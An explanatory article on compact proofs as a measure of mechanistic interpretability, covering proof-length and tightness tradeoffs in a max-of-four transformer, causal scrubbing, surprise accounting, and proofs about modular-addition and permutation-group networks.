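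The leftovers in the attention scores look like random noise but are not quite random. The team replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random draws from the same distribution and multiplied the matrices out. The largest spread within a row averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 1.85 in the real model. The errors were larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up, so training did less to remove them.

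The researchers' understanding of the model came from ordinary interpretability methods, and the proofs did not change it. The paper acknowledges that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". The evidence that proofs provide understanding is therefore weaker than the evidence that understanding helps in writing them.

### Testing faithfulness at a fixed length

Gross and colleagues also asked whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. Many of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention table as rank one, which is never exactly true but is closer to true in some of the 151 models than in others. The team measured how close by dividing the table's largest singular value by its second largest, so a higher ratio means a better fit. The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

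Bounds were tighter for models with higher ratios. The trend was clearest for the strategy that limits the leftover by its largest singular value, where the best-fitting line was

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with R² = 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. The slope is shallow. A model one standard deviation above the average gains less than 3 points of tightness. For the longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

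The result is in the expected direction, but it is a weak test because the proof strategy itself makes a correlation likely. After the prover removes the rank-one part of a table, the largest singular value of what remains is roughly the table's second-largest singular value, so the proof's error term is almost the same number as the ratio's denominator. The experiment also applies one interpretation to many models, but grading explanations requires comparing many interpretations of one model.

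Within each class of proof, a more faithful understanding goes with a tighter bound, but when all the strategies are pooled, the proofs that use the most understanding have the loosest bounds (an instance of Simpson's paradox). The slides from Topos Institute present this as a puzzle about why more structure does not always mean a better bound. Gross and colleagues answer that understanding serves to compress, and that compression is lossy unless the model is perfectly compressible. Length and tightness therefore have to be considered together, and the method does not determine which explanation is better when one gives a shorter proof and another a tighter bound.

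Gross suggested to Filan that tightness could measure how faithful an explanation is, and that the proof's growth rate could separately measure how deep it goes. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights *times* the number of data points. With an ideal explanation, a checker would go through the weights once and the data once, so the number of steps would be the number of weights *plus* the number of data points. He said that everyone's interpretability work is "horrible" if judged strictly by compact proofs, but that most of it aims to discover structure rather than provide guarantees, and is going decently well at that.

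### Causal scrubbing

If the link between proof length and understanding is this weak, other measures of understanding might work better. The best-known candidate is causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022. Chan later co-wrote the compact proofs paper. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the procedure. A researcher draws the hypothesis as a graph of the computations that supposedly matter and matches each one to parts of the real network. The researcher then replaces the network's activations with activations from other inputs that ought to be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. If the network's average loss (its error score) hardly changes, the hypothesis passes the test. A large increase means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

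One hypothesis is that the attention head's output in the four-number model depends only on the largest number. Causal scrubbing could test this by running the model on 17, 5, 42, 30 but replacing the head's output with its output on 3, 42, 9, 11, which has the same maximum. If the model still answers 42, and many similar swaps also leave its answers unchanged, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

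Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, places causal scrubbing in a wider family of tests that intervene on a network's internals, some of which give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Causal scrubbing is a demanding test in this family. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that were more faithful than earlier ones at a very fine level of detail but still did not meet causal scrubbing's standard. The researchers used mean ablation instead, after finding that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behavior it is meant to explain.

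The whole network still gets a perfect score as an explanation of itself, which was Gross's objection. Penalizing explanations for having more nodes in their graphs would not solve this, because a researcher could draw a single node that computes the whole network. Requiring each node to be one of the network's own units would prevent that, but it would also rule out explanations that divide up the computation more naturally.

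He still told Filan that causal scrubbing is "pretty great", and that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it. The tester would also have to count the computation needed both to show that the explanation matches the network and to work out what the explanation predicts.

Compact proofs are more pessimistic than causal scrubbing because they also have to account for behavior that does not occur. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes, but also list every poison that could kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Interpretability researchers rarely attempt this, and for many purposes they may not need to.

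### Short programs and short traces

As another fix, Filan proposed compressing the explanation like a zip file and counting the bits. Gross replied that "it computes max" would then get a perfect score for a network that never makes a mistake, without explaining how that particular network computes the maximum.

A short program can have a long computational trace, which is the record of every step the computation takes. A program that adds 7 to a running total a million times fits on one line, but its trace has a million steps. Shortening the trace requires knowing that repeated addition is multiplication, which gives the same answer in one step. A compact proof has to compress the trace of running the network on every input, so describing that computation as a short loop doesn't make the proof shorter.

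The two kinds of compression can even conflict. Gross gave the example of replacing a network with a much wider one in which only a few units are active on any given input. The new network takes more bits to write down but less computation to run on each input, so a proof about it could be shorter.

But a trace by itself is not an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the trace of a network f on an input x is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has one such proof per input, and these proofs are typically neither concise nor illuminating. A brute-force proof combines the traces for all inputs. Any insight in a compact proof must lie in the reasons that let the checker skip most of them.

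More recent work tries to rescue description length by being stricter about what a description must contain. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the total into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behavior

The first part measures complexity and the second measures faithfulness. They then look for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold. An explanation passes only if a reader can use its description of each component to reconstruct what that component does, to within a set tolerance. Matching the model's outputs is not enough. The description "it computes max" fails because nobody could rebuild the attention table from it, and calling a component "a mathematical function" also fails.

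This deals with Gross's objection, but both terms still count bits of description rather than computation. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and abilities. To automate the scoring, they replace it with an upper bound that they can calculate from the model's structure. Proof length, by contrast, is the same for anyone who counts the operations, but it doesn't account for who is trying to understand the model.

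### Surprise accounting

ARC reads the results on the four-number model more confidently than the paper does, as "a clear demonstration" that shorter proofs explain the model's accuracy better. ARC's own measure, surprise accounting, is meant for explanations that fall short of proof. It asks how surprising a fact about a network remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

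The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the fact would still be by chance. These terms correspond to proof length and tightness, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit.

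ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves read the same 8 inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the output always seems to be TRUE.

With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE. Getting TRUE every time is like tossing 256 heads in a row, so the total is 256 bits.

Next, someone notices that the final gate is an OR. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total drops to 107.25 bits.

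The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two halves' final results form one more pair, making 15 pairs in all. In the 8 pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one member has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Recording this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, although this tendency weakens by a factor of two at every layer as long as the AND and OR gates look random. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

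Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are 7 such pairs, which add 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating a combination of ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half. "Something or its opposite" is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
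|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of the above and the AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In a strict proof, the two middle rows would count for nothing. An OR gate can output FALSE, so knowing only that the circuit ends in one guarantees nothing about how often the output is TRUE. Surprise accounting does count partial understanding, but it can do so very unevenly. The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to state and reduces the remaining surprise by barely more than that, but the last step would not work without it. An automated search that kept only findings with a clear immediate benefit might discard it.

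The method also lets us stop looking when the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's circuit has no further pattern, because its designer made the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. By the same reasoning, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

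The arithmetic is easy here because treating each gate as a coin toss is a natural default. For a trained network, someone has to choose what counts as random before measuring surprise, and a different choice would give a different total. For real networks, ARC plans to start from a generic explanation with free parameters and adjust them by gradient descent while the model is being trained, to minimize the total surprise.

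### Would a reader of the proof understand the model?

An explanation could do well on all of these scores without helping its reader understand. Filan asked Gross about a case where an AI system produces an excellent compact proof, but he reads it and feels unenlightened. Gross accepted that this could happen. But the proof would already have settled whether a short explanation exists, leaving the gap between "the language of math and the language of your brain", which he regards as a translation problem. He is optimistic that the main obstacle is length, and that a person could learn to follow an explanation short enough to fit in their head.

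The existing proofs suggest that the translator would have a lot to cut. When Filan asked how much of a proof is the core story and how much is error terms, Gross said essentially all of it is error terms. The proofs explain both how a network could do the task at all and why this particular set of weights comes close enough to doing it that way. People usually want to know the first, which takes very little of the computation. Gross thinks it may be necessary to separate the two before anyone tries to read the result.

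Another, more basic doubt is whether brevity is what makes an explanation intelligible. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper that links understanding to compression, accepts that compression always reflects some sensitivity to structure but argues that it "underdetermines what is understood". A file compressor uses patterns in a text without understanding what the text is about. Similarly, a prover might shorten a proof by exploiting a numerical regularity in the weights that has little to do with the task.

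Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, come to a more favorable view of compact proofs. They drew up a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science and used it to compare four approaches: clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal circuit analysis and compact proofs. They judged compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account. (Jaburi is not a neutral judge, having contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.)

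But they also say that the field needs a clear definition of simplicity. An explanation can be simple because it mentions few entities, takes few bits to state, or can be generated by a short program, and these measures may rank the same explanations differently. Proof length adds another measure, the amount of computation needed to check the explanation. Researchers could test whether it tracks what people find simple by giving proofs of different lengths to people who did not write them and asking them to predict what the model will do when someone alters its weights.

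## Can the method handle the nonlinear layers of a network?

The proofs for the four-number transformer depend on its having no MLP, since everything in the model except the softmax multiplies out into five tables. A layer of ReLU neurons can't be multiplied out this way. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron splits the inputs into those that switch it on and those that leave it off. Each added neuron can double the number of on-off combinations, so a layer of 512 neurons allows up to 2⁵¹². Within any one combination the layer is linear and easy to summarize, but a prover has to know which combination each input produces, and the obvious way to find out is to run the input through the network. Gross told Filan that once nonlinearities sit between the matrices, considering all the ways they might interact becomes equivalent to brute force.

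Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, measure the difficulty by counting parameters. Ten 100-by-100 matrices in a row can be multiplied into a single matrix with 10,000 entries. With a ReLU between each pair, they can't be combined this way, so all 100,000 entries remain. Interpretability researchers often describe the inputs and outputs of a nonlinear layer without explaining how it computes the outputs. This leaves all the layer's free parameters unexplained, which makes it hard to detect anomalous behavior or give strong guarantees.

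Gross co-wrote this paper and another that also compresses a ReLU layer. Both use small networks trained on tasks from algebra.

### Numbers on a circle

The model of Yip and colleagues adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59. The trained model gets all 3,481 possible pairs right. Its attention is constant, which makes it simpler than an ordinary transformer. It looks up a vector for each number, averages the two vectors, passes the result through 512 ReLU neurons and outputs 59 logits.

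Earlier researchers had found that such models place the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/59 of a full turn, so the number a is at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/59. Going past 58 brings you back to 0, as in modular addition. The model the team studied most closely uses four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Averaging the vectors for a and b gives the midpoint between their two points on the circle. Seen from the center, this midpoint lies in the direction ω(a + b)/2, which is half the angle of the right answer, so the neurons have to double the angle. (The midpoint may lie in the opposite direction, but doubling turns that half-turn error into a full turn, which makes no difference.) Ziqian Zhong and others described this method in 2023 and named it the "pizza" algorithm. They ran every input through the layer to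 show that it doubles the angle, but did not show how it does so.

### From neurons to an integral

Yip and colleagues found the answer by writing the weights as angles. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one circle and has its own angle φ on it. If the midpoint lies in the direction s = ω(a + b)/2, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU[cos(s + φ)]. Its effect on the logit for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(ωc + 2φ), so the output angle is twice the input angle. For frequency 12, a straight line fits the measured angles with R² above 0.99.

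The neurons on one circle together add this amount to the logit for c:

Σ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(s + φᵢ)] · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

The whole sum is also multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, which is the same for every candidate. Now imagine plotting the product of the last two factors as a curve, with φ running once around the circle. Each neuron is a rectangle, with width wᵢ and the height of the curve at φᵢ. With many neurons, the sum approximates the area under the curve:

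∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

To see why, measure angles from the midpoint's direction by setting θ = s + φ. The curve repeats after a full turn, so the starting point does not affect the area. Writing d for ω(c − a − b), the integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(d + 2θ) dθ

The second factor expands to cos d · cos 2θ − sin d · sin 2θ. The part with sin 2θ cancels, because its values to the left and right of θ = 0 are equal and opposite. ReLU(cos θ) is zero outside the half-turn from −π/2 to π/2, which leaves

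cos d · ∫ cos θ · cos 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos d

This is largest when d is a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer.

ReLU affects the result only through the constant ⅔, which would become 4/3 if ReLU were replaced with the absolute value and π/2 if it were replaced with squaring. Gross pointed out to Filan that most of the proof follows from the symmetry, so the prover only has to establish that the remaining integral is positive. The prover no longer has to track which neurons are on for which inputs, because changing the input only rotates the same picture.

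### A version with eight neurons

A smaller version, adding modulo 5 on a single circle, shows how good the approximation can be. The five numbers sit 72° apart. For 1 + 2, the points are at 72° and 144°, so the midpoint's direction is 108°. Give the network eight neurons at angles 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, each with a rectangle one eighth of a turn wide (0.785 radians). Only the neurons at 180°, 225°, 270° and 315° switch on, with activations of 0.309, 0.891, 0.951 and 0.454. Multiplying by the output factors and the width gives these scores:

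| Candidate answer | Sum over eight neurons | Exact integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.504 | −0.539 |
| 1 | −0.482 | −0.539 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.206 |

The right answer, 3, wins easily, and no score is off by more than 0.057.

A proof has to bound this error without trying every input. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so within a rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. This worst-case error adds up to 0.31 over a rectangle 0.785 wide, and to 2.47 over all eight. This bound is valid but far larger than the 0.667 we are trying to approximate. It is inversely proportional to the number of evenly spaced neurons, so it takes 30 of them to bring it below 0.667.

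### The bounds on the trained network

For the real network, the checker sorts the neurons by angle, treats their weights as widths and adds up one error term per neuron. The total holds for every a, b and c, so the work grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of neurons times the number of inputs. Another term covers output angles that are slightly off from exactly double. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the checker applies this method only to the |x|/2 part. The x/2 part is linear, so tables can handle it as they did in the four-number model.

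The results, as fractions of the integral's average size, were:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (brute force) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, which is a weak standard, because predicting zero every time would give an error of 1. The bounds show that the layer computes something like this integral, but they do not guarantee that the model gets any particular sum right. They also leave out several smaller parts of the network, including the path around the MLP and the MLP's bias terms. The paper lists as future work a bound that covers every part of the network and a description of the whole model that a checker could verify in linear time. This compact proof therefore covers one layer's main mechanism, whereas the four-number proofs cover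 the accuracy of a complete model.

The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 models trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron. Those 100 models had 358 circles in total, and the actual errors were all small on 82% of these circles. For this group, the median bound was 47% of what predicting zero would give.

### Why do the chosen points work so well?

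The proved error bounds are more than ten times the actual errors. Gross called the bounds "kind of bad" and told Filan that the gap reflects something the team does not understand. They know which angles the network uses, but not why those angles approximate the integral so well. One rectangle may overestimate the area while another nearby underestimates it, so that the two errors cancel. The proof instead adds up the sizes of the errors, because nobody on the team knew how to prove the cancellation without much computation.

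Later work explains part of this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that when the angles are symmetric around the circle and the neurons cover a range of frequencies, the errors of individual neurons cancel when their outputs are combined. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, a post that summarizes this line of research, describes the angles within each frequency as evenly spread and notes that the doubling of the output angle emerges from training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even a ReLU network built with random angles gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

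Chance alone probably does not explain the trained network, though. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring angles average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as random placement. By a rough calculation, the same number of equally weighted rectangles at random angles would typically miss the integral by about a quarter of its average size. The trained network misses by 5%, so its weights must compensate for the uneven gaps. Tightening the proof would require a quick way to check this compensation in a given set of weights, which a theorem about symmetric angles or very wide networks does not provide.

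The pizza algorithm has a weakness when two numbers sit on opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is near the center and its direction hardly registers. The model's logits show much less of this weakness than the pizza formula predicts. The formula for the earlier "clock" algorithm, which has no such weakness, fits them with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. Yip and colleagues found the reason by looking inside the layer, where most neurons also respond faintly to a second circle with twice the frequency. Two numbers half a turn apart on the first circle are a full turn apart on the second, so they coincide there and their midpoint is as far from the center as possible. The faint signal is therefore strongest for the pairs that the main signal handles worst.

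*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm anyway. In addition modulo 59, for example, a neuron on a circle with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers about four away, since 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

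### Networks that combine rearrangements

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to a harder family of tasks in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (titled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability* in an earlier version). A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, some member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have one that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59.

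The paper's main example is the symmetric group S5, whose members are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two of them means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output their combination, xy. It has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 14,400 (120²) possible inputs.

Two published accounts already described how such networks work. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed one in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that combining members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent ones, and the circles in modular addition are examples. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them with its ReLU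 neurons, and picks the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. It does not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

Dashiell Stander and others gave a rival account in 2024, based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, the 120 rearrangements split into five blocks of 24 according to where they send the first object. They found that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant within blocks of this kind. A typical neuron stays off when the combined rearrangement sends some object a to some position b. When the neuron is on, it raises the scores of all the rearrangements that do *not* send a to b. With enough neurons, the correct answer is the only one whose score is raised by every neuron that is on. But the account leaves out how strongly the neurons respond when they are on, as well as a bias term that is large in practice.

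### The corners of a solid

Wu and colleagues found structure that connects the two accounts. Each of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects, for example, corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves corners onto corners. The matrices describing these movements form an irreducible representation, and the movements that send one chosen corner to another form a coset. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation only shuffles, like these corners (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation). For S5, the most important ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

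Each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, b and b′. Ideally every one of the 25 pairs is present, and all the neurons share one fixed direction a. Up to a constant factor, they give a candidate answer z the score

−Σ ReLU[a · (b − b′)] · (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners and x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. The network itself applies ReLU to a quantity that depends on x and y. Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the corners, though, relabeling the corners moves x and y out of the ReLU without changing the total. The shift of the integral's starting point does the same job in modular addition.

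If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves all five corners in place. The product of a corner with itself is 4/5, and its product with any other corner is −1/5. The ReLU factor is zero whenever b and b′ are the same, so only the −1/5 terms count, and the minus sign in front makes them raise the score. A wrong answer moves some corners onto others, which brings in 4/5 terms with a nonzero ReLU factor, and the minus sign makes these lower the score.

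Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights come from such a set of corners exactly when the weights satisfy both earlier descriptions. The corners also explain why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size, a pattern that Chughtai's team had noticed but neither earlier account could explain. The more common one needs a set of 5 corners, and therefore at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 corners and at least 100 neurons.

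### An idealized model and its margin

The proof uses these findings to build an idealized model that follows the formula exactly. The checker receives the real weights and a list that labels each neuron with its representation and corners. It confirms that the labels describe ρ-sets, then builds the idealized model. This model's scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so changing x and y reorders the same 120 scores. The margin, which is the right answer's lead over the runner-up, is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs, and the checker can find it by running the idealized model once.

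The checker then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones on each input. If the margin is larger than that, the real network must also be right. As in the four-number proofs, a mistaken interpretation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

Brute force takes a number of steps proportional to 128 × 120³, while the proof needs only 128 × 120². In theory the proof could be about 120 times faster, but its measured time was 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force.

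The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest, although brute force shows that practically all 100 are accurate. Such a split is likely when the margin is constant, because an error term that exceeds the margin on one input will probably exceed it on most others.

The explanation held for 55 of the 100 networks, and their average bound was 91.7%. In some of the remaining networks, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training found a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of corners were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum much as the modular addition network approximates an integral.

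When the team turned the coset account into a proof, it gave a bound of 0% for every network. The computation it required grew at the same rate as for the corner-based proof, so the team could compare rival explanations of the same networks at similar proof length, which the four-number experiments had not done. The result favors the corner-based explanation, but Wu and colleagues are cautious about treating it as evidence against the coset account. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

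They also showed that some experimental tests do little to separate the explanations. Stander's team had supported the coset account by altering their networks. For instance, flipping the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both inputs' weights left it intact. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53 and got results in the same direction, even though the coset account cannot apply there, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no nontrivial cosets.

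The corner-based proof gave non-vacuous bounds for two other groups, but its explanation failed for 48% of the networks trained on S4 (rearrangements of four objects) and 78% of those trained on A5 (half of the members of S5). The team also tried to bound the networks' loss, which measures confidence as well as correctness, but got no meaningful bound. This matters for language models because researchers usually judge them by loss.

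### What carried over

Gross told Filan he had feared that the tedious work of bounding errors in the four-number proofs would be useful for nothing else, but it turned out to be "exactly the same" for modular addition and group operations. He compares it to the statistical tests in an experimental science, which stay much the same whatever the hypothesis. The published proofs are less alike than this suggests. Each replaces the real network with a cleaner one and adds up the worst possible differences, but the inequalities vary, with the modular addition proof bounding the slope of a curve and the group proof bounding the sizes of matrices and activations.

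The use of symmetry carried over more directly. In modular addition, a neuron's output angle is the sum of its two input angles, which are equal. Wu and colleagues guessed by analogy that in the group networks a neuron's output matrix would be the product of its two input matrices, and they confirmed this in the weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since proved that, for any finite group, training an idealized two-layer network produces this kind of structure with probability 1, with each neuron using a single irreducible representation.

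Filan objected that group theory is the study of symmetry, so it is no surprise to find symmetry in networks that learn groups, and language does not look nearly so symmetric. Gross replied that the symmetry in these proofs comes down to two simpler facts: some differences between inputs are irrelevant, and the network treats the remaining cases alike. He expects both in language. Synonyms should behave the same way, for example, so a proof could merge them into a single case. More generally, he argued, a network that generalizes at all must be handling unseen inputs much like ones it has seen. (*Interactions between crosscoder features* starts on the nonlinear layers of language models by measuring how much features interfere with each other at each neuron.)

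His argument makes it plausible that language models contain compressible structure, but not that a proof can compress it. In a group, the symmetry of the task is exact, so a proof needs an error term only for the network's imperfections. Synonyms, however, are interchangeable only some of the time. A proof that merged two of them would have to count every input on which the model treats them differently as error, in addition to any noise from the weights.

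## Why do the guarantees weaken as proofs get shorter, and can that be repaired?

On the four-number task, the guaranteed accuracy falls from about 95% for the cubic proof to less than 30% for the shortest ones. Much of the loss comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, meaning small leftover terms in the weights that have no known pattern. The noise barely affects what a model does, but a prover without a short argument for this must assume that the terms combine in the most harmful way.

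### Four small leftovers

The attention table EQKE shows the problem most clearly. It is the product of the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. To separate the table's dominant rank-one part from the rest without multiplying it out, Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into one or two main pieces and a leftover. Any product that includes a main piece takes little work to compute exactly. The remaining term is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries look normally distributed.

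The proof needs a limit on how far apart two scores in the same row of this product can be. In the model that the team studied most closely, the true figure is 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftovers shift attention by only about a quarter of a step. To find the 1.85, however, the checker has to multiply all four leftovers together, and the shorter proofs exist to avoid that work. Other methods give higher limits:

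| How the checker limits the spread | Limit | In steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply until two matrices remain, then use the max row-diff trick | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the finished product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four leftovers | 43 | 6 |
| Use the max row-diff trick repeatedly, without multiplying any matrices | 97 | 14 |
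| Multiply the overall sizes of the four leftovers (root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

The limits in the table are all valid and describe the same harmless numbers. The last limit is useless because the numbers in this task only go up to 63.

A high limit weakens the guarantee because the shorter proofs then need a wider gap between the maximum and the smaller numbers. A proof that allows for 14 steps of noise needs a gap of 17 or 18 instead of three or four, and only about 30% of sequences meet that condition. The actual result was close to this rough estimate: the team proved 29.3% accuracy for this model using the limit of 97 and a quick bound on the direct path. They proved 63.5% using the limit of 5.67 and the same bound on the direct path.

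### Why the worst case is so much larger

An artificial example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose every entry in the four leftover matrices is randomly +1 or −1, and the three inner dimensions of their product are each 32, as in this model. Each entry of the product is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about √32,768, or 181, in size. If all the terms had the same sign, its size would be 32,768. The worst case is therefore about 181 (32^1.5) times the typical size.

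A checker who looks only at the sizes of the entries can't tell these two situations apart. To rule out the bad one, the checker has to look at how the signs line up across matrices, which takes most of the computation needed to multiply them. In the real model, the limit of 97 is about 52 times the true spread of 1.85. This ratio is lower than 181 partly because 1.85 is the largest spread in any row, not a typical one.

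Depth makes the problem worse. In the same illustration, each additional matrix multiplies the ratio by √32, or about 5.7. If the matrices were 4,096 wide, each additional one would multiply the ratio by 64, and ten would multiply it by about 10¹⁸.

Filan asked Gross why a prover shouldn't just multiply the matrices, since that takes far less work than running every input. Gross agreed that it isn't so bad, even for a vocabulary of 50,000. So in the four-number model, the noise is a problem only for a prover who wants the shortest proofs. Nonlinear layers can't be multiplied out, which removes this option, and they widen the errors. If noise can move a neuron's input anywhere between −1 and 1, the prover doesn't know whether the neuron is on. The proof must allow for both cases, and the next layer starts with a wider range of possible inputs.

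### Proving that there is no pattern

A proof can't simply assume that the leftovers are random and will cancel. A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, and the claim that these numbers have no pattern that matters needs its own proof. ARC argues that such claims are hard to prove throughout mathematics and science. The digits of π look random, and everyone expects each digit to turn up a tenth of the time, but ARC describes a proof of this as out of reach. Its other examples include certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input until the output looks random, and the spread of a gas through a room. In each case, people believe the claim without a proof because they know of nothing that would make it false.

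Gross and colleagues speculate that the same is often true inside neural networks, and that there may be no short explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer, or at least none that a person could follow.

A prover also cannot assume that the leftovers are random. In the team's test with random draws, the real spread was 1.85, about four standard deviations above the random average of 1.31, so a proof that made this assumption would have rested on a false statement. The effect is modest, though, since 1.85 is still far closer to 1.31 than to 97.

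### Training the noise away

One repair is to fine-tune the network, meaning train it a little further, to suppress noise until a proof becomes possible. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that take this approach. The gain could be large because reductions in the four leftovers multiply. If fine-tuning halved each of them, the limit of 97 would fall by a factor of 16, to about 6. This would probably not hurt the four-number model's performance, since Gross recalled that replacing the attention table with its rank-one part slightly improves it.

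The resulting theorem covers only the fine-tuned network, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version and accept any loss in performance. A tight bound is also weaker evidence that an explanation was right about the original network if fine-tuning has pushed the network toward that explanation.

It also works only on noise that has no use anywhere in the network. Gross said that in a larger model, much of what looks like noise in one circuit comes from other circuits that are doing something important. Suppressing that apparent noise would break those circuits.

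### Arranging the weights systematically

Gross thinks provers will require something like derandomization to handle noise that the network needs. Derandomization means replacing random choices with systematic ones that work just as well. His example is a large collection of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Almost all pairs are nearly at right angles, so the vectors hardly interfere with each other. But a checker has to compare every pair to confirm this, and Gross said that a much faster method would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. The alternative is to choose the vectors by a rule that limits how much any two can overlap.

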